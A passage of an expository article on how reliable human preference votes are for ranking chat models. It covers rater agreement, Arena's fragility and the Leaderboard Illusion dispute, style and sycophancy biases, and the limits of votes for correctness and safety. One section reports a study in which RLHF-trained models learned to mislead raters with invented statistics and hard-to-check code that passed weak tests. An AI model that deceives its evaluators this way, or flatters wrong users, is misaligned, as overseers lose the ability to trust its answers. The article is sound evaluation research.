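independent ones. Take 1,000 votes and a correlation of 0.05. If 500 people cast two votes each, the votes are worth about 950 independent ones. If ten people cast 100 each, they are worth about 170, and no number of further votes from the same ten people would raise that above 200. The formula works the same way for prompts. Fifty votes on one prompt show which answer people prefer to that prompt, and say little about the next one.

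Lee checked whether correlation within prompts made Arena's results less certain and found practically no effect. Over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there was almost no such correlation to detect. The check didn't cover correlation between votes by the same person.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for how the same raters behave across items. Differences between models became harder to establish, and the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another. The data were ratings rather than pairwise choices, but a preference study with a small panel has the same problem. Its analysts should calculate margins of error by resampling whole raters and whole prompts instead of single votes. Limiting the number of votes per person also helps.

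### Side by side or one at a time?

Comparison is supposed to be easier than grading, and two trials tested this by having the same people do both. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge news translations in three ways. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or simply chose the better of two. The same three people judged each text every time. Krippendorff's alpha for which translation was better was:

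| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Seeing the translations together made almost no difference to agreement when translators only had to choose between them. Agreement improved substantially only when translators compared translations and marked errors at the same time, and only in German. Choosing without marking errors cost about a third less than the one-at-a-time method, and all three methods ranked the translation systems similarly.

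No answer key existed, so higher agreement doesn't prove better judgement. Another result from Song and colleagues comes closer to measuring quality. When the same error appeared in two translations, translators who judged them one at a time marked it in both only 27% of the time in Chinese and 45% in German. When they judged the translations side by side, those figures rose to 68% and 79%. This is an improvement because a comparison is unfair if only one system loses points for a mistake both made, although translators can also mark a correct phrase as wrong in both.

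Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a similar trial on conversations with an assistant. They trained 33 computer science students and gave them 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. Two students judged each pair, once by grading each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between them.

Dsouza and Kovatchev measured a weighted kappa of 0.48 for grades and 0.43 for preferences that included a strength rating, but as with the MENLO grades, the two figures aren't directly comparable. When they converted the grades into preferences, kappa was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct choices. They found no evidence that comparing responses gives better data than grading them. NVIDIA's raters, however, agreed more when they compared responses directly, so the advantage may depend on the raters or the instructions.

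The students were also inconsistent with themselves. A student's grades implied the same preference as that student's direct choice on 60% of pairs, counting ties, which is about as often as two different students gave the same direct answer (59%).

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty of a judgement depends more on the format than on the pair, because only about a quarter of the pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 11%, so some pairs seem to be harder than others. But with two students per pair, strong disagreement is partly due to chance, and the overlap might be small even between two rounds of the same format.

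### Rubrics, entry tests and written reasons

Written criteria don't guarantee agreement. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) recruited four students who were keen on the subject and gave them guidelines and unlimited time. The students judged answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, rating five qualities that included reasoning and organisation. Fleiss' kappa ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27. When Meta rewrote its guidelines for the MENLO study, agreement rose in German and Hindi but fell in Italian.

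A rubric can also raise agreement without improving the judgements. If it tells raters to prefer the shorter answer whenever they are unsure, they will agree more often, but this won't help users who want detail. Researchers could test whether a rubric improves judgements by including pairs in which one response contains a known error and randomly assigning raters to work with or without the rubric.

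An entry test with checkable answers selects raters who can spot mistakes. If the test instead compares applicants' choices with the researchers' own, it selects people who share the researchers' taste, and some of the agreement measured later will result from that selection. Either kind of test may raise agreement only modestly, since HREF's screened raters still agreed just 67% of the time.

A tie button usually lowers raw agreement, but it can reduce the number of votes a study needs. Lee found a median tie rate of 11% on well-sampled Arena pairs and 21% on near-ties. With 21% ties, a study that needs 730 decisive votes has to collect about 925. The total is the same whether the analyst drops the ties or counts them as half a win for each side. Without the button, the study needs about 1,170 votes to detect the same difference if people who would have called a tie choose at random. If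 they lean even slightly towards the better response, their choices add some information, and the advantage of the button shrinks or disappears.

Zhao and colleagues propose, but did not test, asking voters for written reasons, which might make careless people think harder or give up. The closest evidence is the error marking in the translation trial, which makes translators justify a choice. It raised agreement noticeably in only one of the two language pairs. Writing reasons also takes time, and if it doubles the time per vote, it has to improve the results as much as collecting twice as many votes would.

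### Random votes and missing votes

Zhao and colleagues tested how careless voters could affect a leaderboard. They took about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models, replaced some with random votes, and recalculated the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st.

Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, which narrows the gaps between models but doesn't favour any particular one, so the five-place moves were mostly luck. They may also reflect uncertainty in the original ranking more than the effect of the bad votes. The average model appeared in about 1,700 comparisons, so its win rate was already uncertain by about 2.4 points either way, and several mid-table models can fit inside that range. A fresh sample of honest votes might have moved the same models just as far, but Zhao and colleagues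 don't report that comparison.

Dishonest votes are more damaging because they all favour the same model. When Zhao and colleagues made 10% of the votes favour a chosen model, each of the three models they tried this with rose four to nine places.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader:

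| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved the second-placed version of GPT-4 ahead of the first-placed version. Both votes were losses by the second-placed version, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley–Terry scores. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss moves its score about nine times as far as a win.

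This is a worst case, because Huang and colleagues searched for the most influential votes. Deleting two votes at random would almost never change anything. The result still shows that first and second place were practically tied, but a margin of error would have shown that too.

A ranking can be fragile in this sense even when it has little statistical uncertainty. Suppose A beats B by 510,000 votes to 490,000. Luck could not plausibly explain that lead, but removing just over 20,000 of A's wins, about 2% of all votes, would reverse it. Collecting more votes reduces the uncertainty but does not much increase the share that would have to be removed to reverse the ranking.

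Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier because it has expert raters and carefully designed questions. A larger gap between first and second place among its six models would explain the result just as well. The basketball results were nearly as fragile as Arena's, and careless raters can't explain that fragility.

### The Leaderboard Illusion dispute

Leaderboard scores can mislead even when every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test many versions and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

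The best of several scores is too high on average, because the top version tends to have had lucky votes. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect but describe its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that the true effect was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes arrive. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions. In Arena's view, a benchmark is meant to find the version that people really prefer.

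A rough calculation supports Arena's claim about the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes per version, chance gives each score a standard deviation of about six points, so the highest score among 50 equally good versions would be about 14 points too high on average. The effect grows with fewer votes, and with 1,000 per version, the highest of 27 scores would be about 22 points too high.

But even 11 points is more than the seven that separated Arena's top two models.

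Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal quality. The objection still stands, because a developer who can publish only the higher score benefits from chance differences like this one.

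The other main complaint was unequal treatment. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, and that on some days a single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of comparisons. The highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to please users, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit several versions.

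Arena also claimed that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. Much of that disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only their weights public, for a total of 38.6%.

They also found that 205 of 243 public models had stopped appearing in comparisons, though Arena listed only 47 as retired. A model that is no longer compared keeps a score based on old opponents and prompts, which makes the model harder to compare with newer ones.

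Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, provides for a public list of retired models. Developers may still test several private versions and see the results, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a score. If those votes came before the model's release, Arena labels the score preliminary until it has enough new votes.

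The label warns readers about the bias, but as long as the old votes still count, new ones can only dilute it. A score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes would still be about five points too high after 3,000 more. Counting only votes cast after release would remove the bias, though new models would take longer to reach the leaderboard.

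## What do preference judgements measure?

Even thousands of honest, independent votes show only which response people preferred, not why. They may have preferred it because it was correct, useful or clearly written, because it agreed with them, or because it was satisfying to read at the time. These qualities often, but not always, occur together.

Suppose a user with a cold writes that antibiotics should clear it up and asks how to get some. One response warmly agrees and lists, under neat headings, what to tell the doctor. The other explains that colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't affect, and suggests rest. If the user votes for the first response, the reason could be its layout, its tone or its agreement with the user. The vote can't reflect whether the advice worked, because the user votes before following it.

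### What people say they look for

Users say they care most about correctness. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical users, about how they try out models. When asked what they judge answers by, 92% selected correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fits the way they work.

In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) gave GPT-4o 18,319 early Arena votes and asked it why each user might have preferred the winning response. It listed clarity for 48% of votes, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29% and conciseness for 15%. The researchers then showed a sample of the pairs to 50 people, who picked GPT-4o's reason from a list more than 70% of the time. But these people were also guessing why a stranger had voted, so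 their agreement shows only that the reasons are plausible.

These figures are consistent. Voters can consider correctness essential and still choose the clearer answer when both seem right, because accuracy affects their vote only when they notice an error.

### Do raters notice factual errors?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much different errors lower people's opinion of a response. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them from four language models. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. A separate group graded the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Raters saw two texts at a time but graded each one instead of choosing between them.

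Hosking and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts the overall grade from the errors. Refusals lowered the grade most. False statements and misrepresentations of information from the prompt lowered it much less.

False statements can have a low weight even if raters care about them, because some raters don't notice them. If each rater who notices a false statement lowers the grade by a full point, but only four in ten notice it, the average grade falls by just 0.4. Missed errors probably contributed to the low weight here, because even the crowdworkers who were looking for errors agreed less about false statements than about any other kind of error.

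Crowdworkers also let their overall impression of a response affect their answers. As an attention check, the researchers included some responses written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also reported more false statements in them, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. They estimated the true number of errors by checking 300 responses themselves, though these checks weren't fully independent because the researchers knew what they were testing. Crowdworkers missed some false statements, and missed more when the response sounded assertive. They reported more false statements in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found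 fewer.

*Style Over Substance* tested the same weakness with planted errors. GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the language mistakes and the factual errors. One answer about stress recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Crowdworkers made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people with master's degrees made 200. The published Elo scores imply these win rates over a long answer with several major factual errors:

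| Answer compared with the long, badly wrong one | Crowdworkers | People with master's degrees | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Short and correct | 42% | 69% | 79% |
| Long, correct facts, poor grammar | 49% | 78% | 37% |

The crowdworkers slightly preferred correct answers to wrong ones of the same length, but they preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one. The more educated group did much better, although each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, so its win rate is uncertain by around 17 percentage points either way. GPT-4 penalised grammatical errors more than factual errors.

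Asking separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language made GPT-4 better at penalising false answers, but did not significantly improve the crowdworkers' judgements. A rater who hasn't checked the facts can't usefully answer a question about accuracy.

### Length, layout and confidence

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used existing preference data to look for the traits that people favour in responses. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label which response in each pair showed more of a trait, such as bold and italic text, and compared these labels with people's choices.

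One of their measures, relevance, is the share of pairs in which the two responses differ in a trait, regardless of which one people preferred. It doesn't measure whether people liked the trait. For bold and italic text, relevance was 0.60 in Arena votes from the summer of 2024, 0.31 in MultiPref and 0.02 in PRISM.

Findeis and colleagues measure how much people like a trait by its strength, which is its relevance multiplied by the kappa between Gemini's answers and people's choices. Strength is roughly the share of pairs in which people chose the response with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the one with less. For bold and italic text, it was 0.08 in Arena, 0.17 in MultiPref and 0.01 in PRISM. MultiPref's raters therefore favoured this formatting more than Arena's voters did, even though the responses in MultiPref differed in it about half as often.

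Strength is low for any rare trait, however much people like it. The published kappas also show how often people chose the response with more of a trait when the two responses differed, leaving out ties:

| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More bold and italic text | 57% | 77% | 68% |
| More structured layout | 62% | 75% | 73% |
| More verbose | 58% | 68% | 64% |
| More confident statements | 62% | 65% | 61% |
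| Admits more limitations or uncertainty | 41% | 53% | 48% |
| More factually correct, according to Gemini | 68% | 76% | 76% |

The encouraging result in the last row is the least trustworthy. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 101 pairs themselves, and Gemini's labels matched theirs 95% of the time on which response was more verbose, but only 64% of the time on which was more correct. Responses that Gemini labelled correct also tended to be longer, better structured and more confident, so its correctness labels could predict votes partly because voters liked those other traits.

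None of these percentages shows that formatting alone makes people prefer a response. Longer responses may contain more of what the user wanted, and responses with numbered lists may also be more clearly reasoned. Expertise made little difference to the preference for length in MultiPref, where specialists chose the more verbose response about 66% of the time and crowdworkers about 69%.

Developers can tune a model to these tastes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Arena's users were voting on a different, experimental version. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts, and Gemini judged the Arena version more verbose in about 98% of pairs. The Arena version also nearly always used more bold text and a more enthusiastic tone. Votes for it were poor evidence of how much people would like the public version, though the comparison doesn't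 show what Meta intended.

Besides adjusting its scores for style, Arena has developed a control for sentiment.

Current models still differ greatly in style. On the same 500 prompts, GPT-5.1 Chat was much less verbose than GPT-4o and used less bold text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more verbose and used more. DSArena votes, which favoured reports with more figures and tables, suggest that presentation is still correlated with winning, although longer responses don't always win.

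The evidence on assertiveness is older. Hosking and colleagues used models that made many simple mistakes, and repeating their experiment with current models would show whether a confident tone still hides errors. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which limits the harm, but their remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, so raters may miss a larger share of them.

### Agreement with the user

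An assistant may agree with a user because the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label how well founded each claim was and grade each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement.

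They applied this to Arena votes, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Meta's Community Alignment. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed with the user more than the alternative, minus the share in which it agreed less:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
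| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters only weakly prefer responses that agree with the user. In Arena, the two responses agreed with the user equally in 52% of pairs. In the other pairs, people chose the response that agreed more 59% of the time, about as often as raters chose the more verbose response in the data that Findeis and colleagues used. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the common explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally reward agreement.

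That conclusion fits the averages better than it fits Arena's +23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Even if that category had only slightly more than the minimum of 100 pairs, the figure would be uncertain by about 13 points either way, which would still show a clear preference for agreement when the user was wrong.

The data from Findeis and colleagues show a similar pattern. In about 5% of Arena pairs, one response was more inclined to agree with the user even when the user was factually wrong, and voters chose that response about 65% of the time. MultiPref's raters chose such responses only about 32% of the time. Both analyses depend on labels from Gemini models, so they may share mistakes about who was right.

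The difference may arise because Arena's voters judge replies to their own claims, while MultiPref's raters judge replies to other people's claims. The person who asked a question knows best whether the answer was useful, but may also be the least willing to hear that the question was based on a mistake.

The gap in Community Alignment may be small for several reasons. Meta designed the dataset to study diverse values, and its raters may have been more alert to bad advice. Its pairs also differed less, with equal agreement in 70% of them. Most of the researchers who made this comparison work at Meta, so an independent test would be useful.

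If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model trained on it may learn to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest counting the valid and invalid claims in a dataset and rebalancing it before training.

### One vote for several qualities

HUMAINE's participants judged four separate qualities as well as the overall winner. They called a tie in 10% of comparisons for the overall winner, 17–20% for communication style, depending on their age, 32–39% for task performance and reasoning, and 65% for trust, ethics and safety.

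If 65% of comparisons were ties on trust, ethics and safety, and only 10% were ties overall, people chose an overall winner in at least 55% of comparisons despite a tie on those criteria. By the same reasoning, at least a fifth of comparisons had an overall winner but a tie on task performance.

Petrova and colleagues offer two explanations for the 65%. The models may have become about equally safe, or an ordinary conversation may give people little to judge safety by. The topics support the second explanation, since people mostly asked for information, often about health, sports, technology or cooking. A conversation about football may not show whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Whichever explanation is right, the overall vote is very weak evidence about safety.

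The separate questions also changed the rankings. xAI's Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on communication style. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second for how smoothly it interacted, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. A company might reasonably prefer Grok 3 for analysing contracts and Magistral Medium for chatting with customers.

Petrova and colleagues favour the overall question for general comparisons because people answer it decisively. Fewer ties make models easier to separate, but people may be decisive because they are judging the quality that is easiest to see. The tie rates are consistent with this, since people found a difference in style more often than a difference in how well the models did the task.

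### When raters can't check the answer

Raters lack the time or skill to check some answers, and training a model on their judgements of such answers can teach it to mislead them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training on people's judgements. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs.

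The researchers trained two versions for the questions, one with a reward model built from Arena votes and the other with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. New raters then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

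| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers that raters approved | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 47% | 70% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41% | 65% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 30% | 48% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate than before. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the same training method worked with a better one.

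After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. One rater approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the raters wrote.

The reading task was extremely hard because raters had three minutes for a passage that would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. With two possible answers, raters were already wrong more than 40% of the time before the training. The programming result is more worrying, because those raters' error rate rose from 31% to 46% even though they were experienced, could run the code and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

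Raters in this study judged one answer at a time. Seeing two answers side by side would at least show them when the answers conflicted, although not which was right. The models were also small and are now old, so the exact figures won't carry over to current assistants.

Stronger models can outmatch experts too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading specialist up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions.

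This study compared numerical answers rather than collecting preferences, so a mismatch between two numbers gave the researchers a reason to look again. Someone choosing between two long derivations in a few minutes would have had no such warning, and might have preferred the one that looked more like the expert's mistaken solution. The method could still miss errors, because an answer that matched a mistaken solution would not have prompted a second look.

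### The case for asking people

Clear presentation is part of a good answer. A correct explanation is of little use to readers who can't follow it, and headings can help a parent find the dose in a page about medicine. If raters prefer a clearer layout for that reason, removing the whole effect of formatting from a score also removes deserved credit. A fair adjustment would need to separate formatting that helps the reader from formatting that only looks thorough, but a vote doesn't show which kind the rater preferred.

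Users also know best what they need. Only the person who asked for a wedding speech knows whether the guests will like the joke about the groom's brother. In a survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of respondents had come across a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often said that benchmarks miss how well a model fits their own work and style. The respondents had volunteered for a survey about trying out models, so they were probably more interested in doing so than most users.

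In a separate experiment, Itzhak and colleagues had model judges compare coding answers as different imaginary users would. When the imaginary user was a beginner, one model's win rate against another was 9% on standard test prompts and 94% on prompts rewritten for that user. No real beginners took part, but the result illustrates why a ranking based on other people's questions may not suit a particular user.

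Automated tests can't replace human votes on open-ended requests. A researcher could write a list of criteria or use a model judge, but somebody still has to decide which criteria matter and whether the judge applies them sensibly, which usually means asking people again.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but thirteenth on HELM, a collection of automated tests. Petrova and colleagues see this as evidence that tests miss qualities people care about. The human judges could also have missed errors that the tests caught. The two rankings alone don't show which explanation is right, and both could be true.

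The defence of preference judgements is strongest for tone, clarity and personal fit, where the user's opinion is most of what matters. Users can decide, for example, whether they need a short answer. The defence is weak for facts, because an answer that calls 1900 a leap year is wrong even if users prefer it.

### Which claims need another test?

A vote can count as good evidence for one claim about an assistant and almost none for another:

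| Claim about the assistant | What a higher win rate shows | What would test it better |
|---|---|---|
| Users like these prefer its answers on prompts like these | The claim itself, given enough votes | Votes from new users on new prompts |
| Its answers are clearer or better in tone | Good evidence, especially if raters answer that question separately | Checking whether readers understand the answer |
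| It is more useful | Some evidence, particularly from the people who asked | Whether users finish the task, and their opinion afterwards |
| It is more often correct | Weak evidence when errors are hard to see | Known answers, or specialists with time to check |
| It corrects users who are wrong | Little evidence, and possibly evidence of the opposite | Prompts that contain false or harmful claims |
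| It is safe | Almost no evidence from ordinary conversations | Dangerous requests, security tests and deliberate attacks |

Of these qualities, usefulness is the hardest to relate to preference judgements because it often becomes clear only after the vote. Someone who asks for a travel plan votes before trying it and missing a recommended connection, and a programmer may like a suggestion that later takes an hour to debug. An Arena-style site could invite some users back a week later to say whether the answer had worked. Those who returned would not be a random sample, but their replies would show whether the response they had preferred was the one that helped.

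A check of correctness is easier to add to an existing study. Specialists in a field could review a few hundred pairs without seeing the votes and record which responses contained a serious error. The most informative pairs would be those in which only one response had such an error. If raters chose the other response in 90% of these pairs, a high win rate would be decent evidence of accuracy in that field. If they chose it in 55%, the win rate would mostly reflect something other than accuracy.
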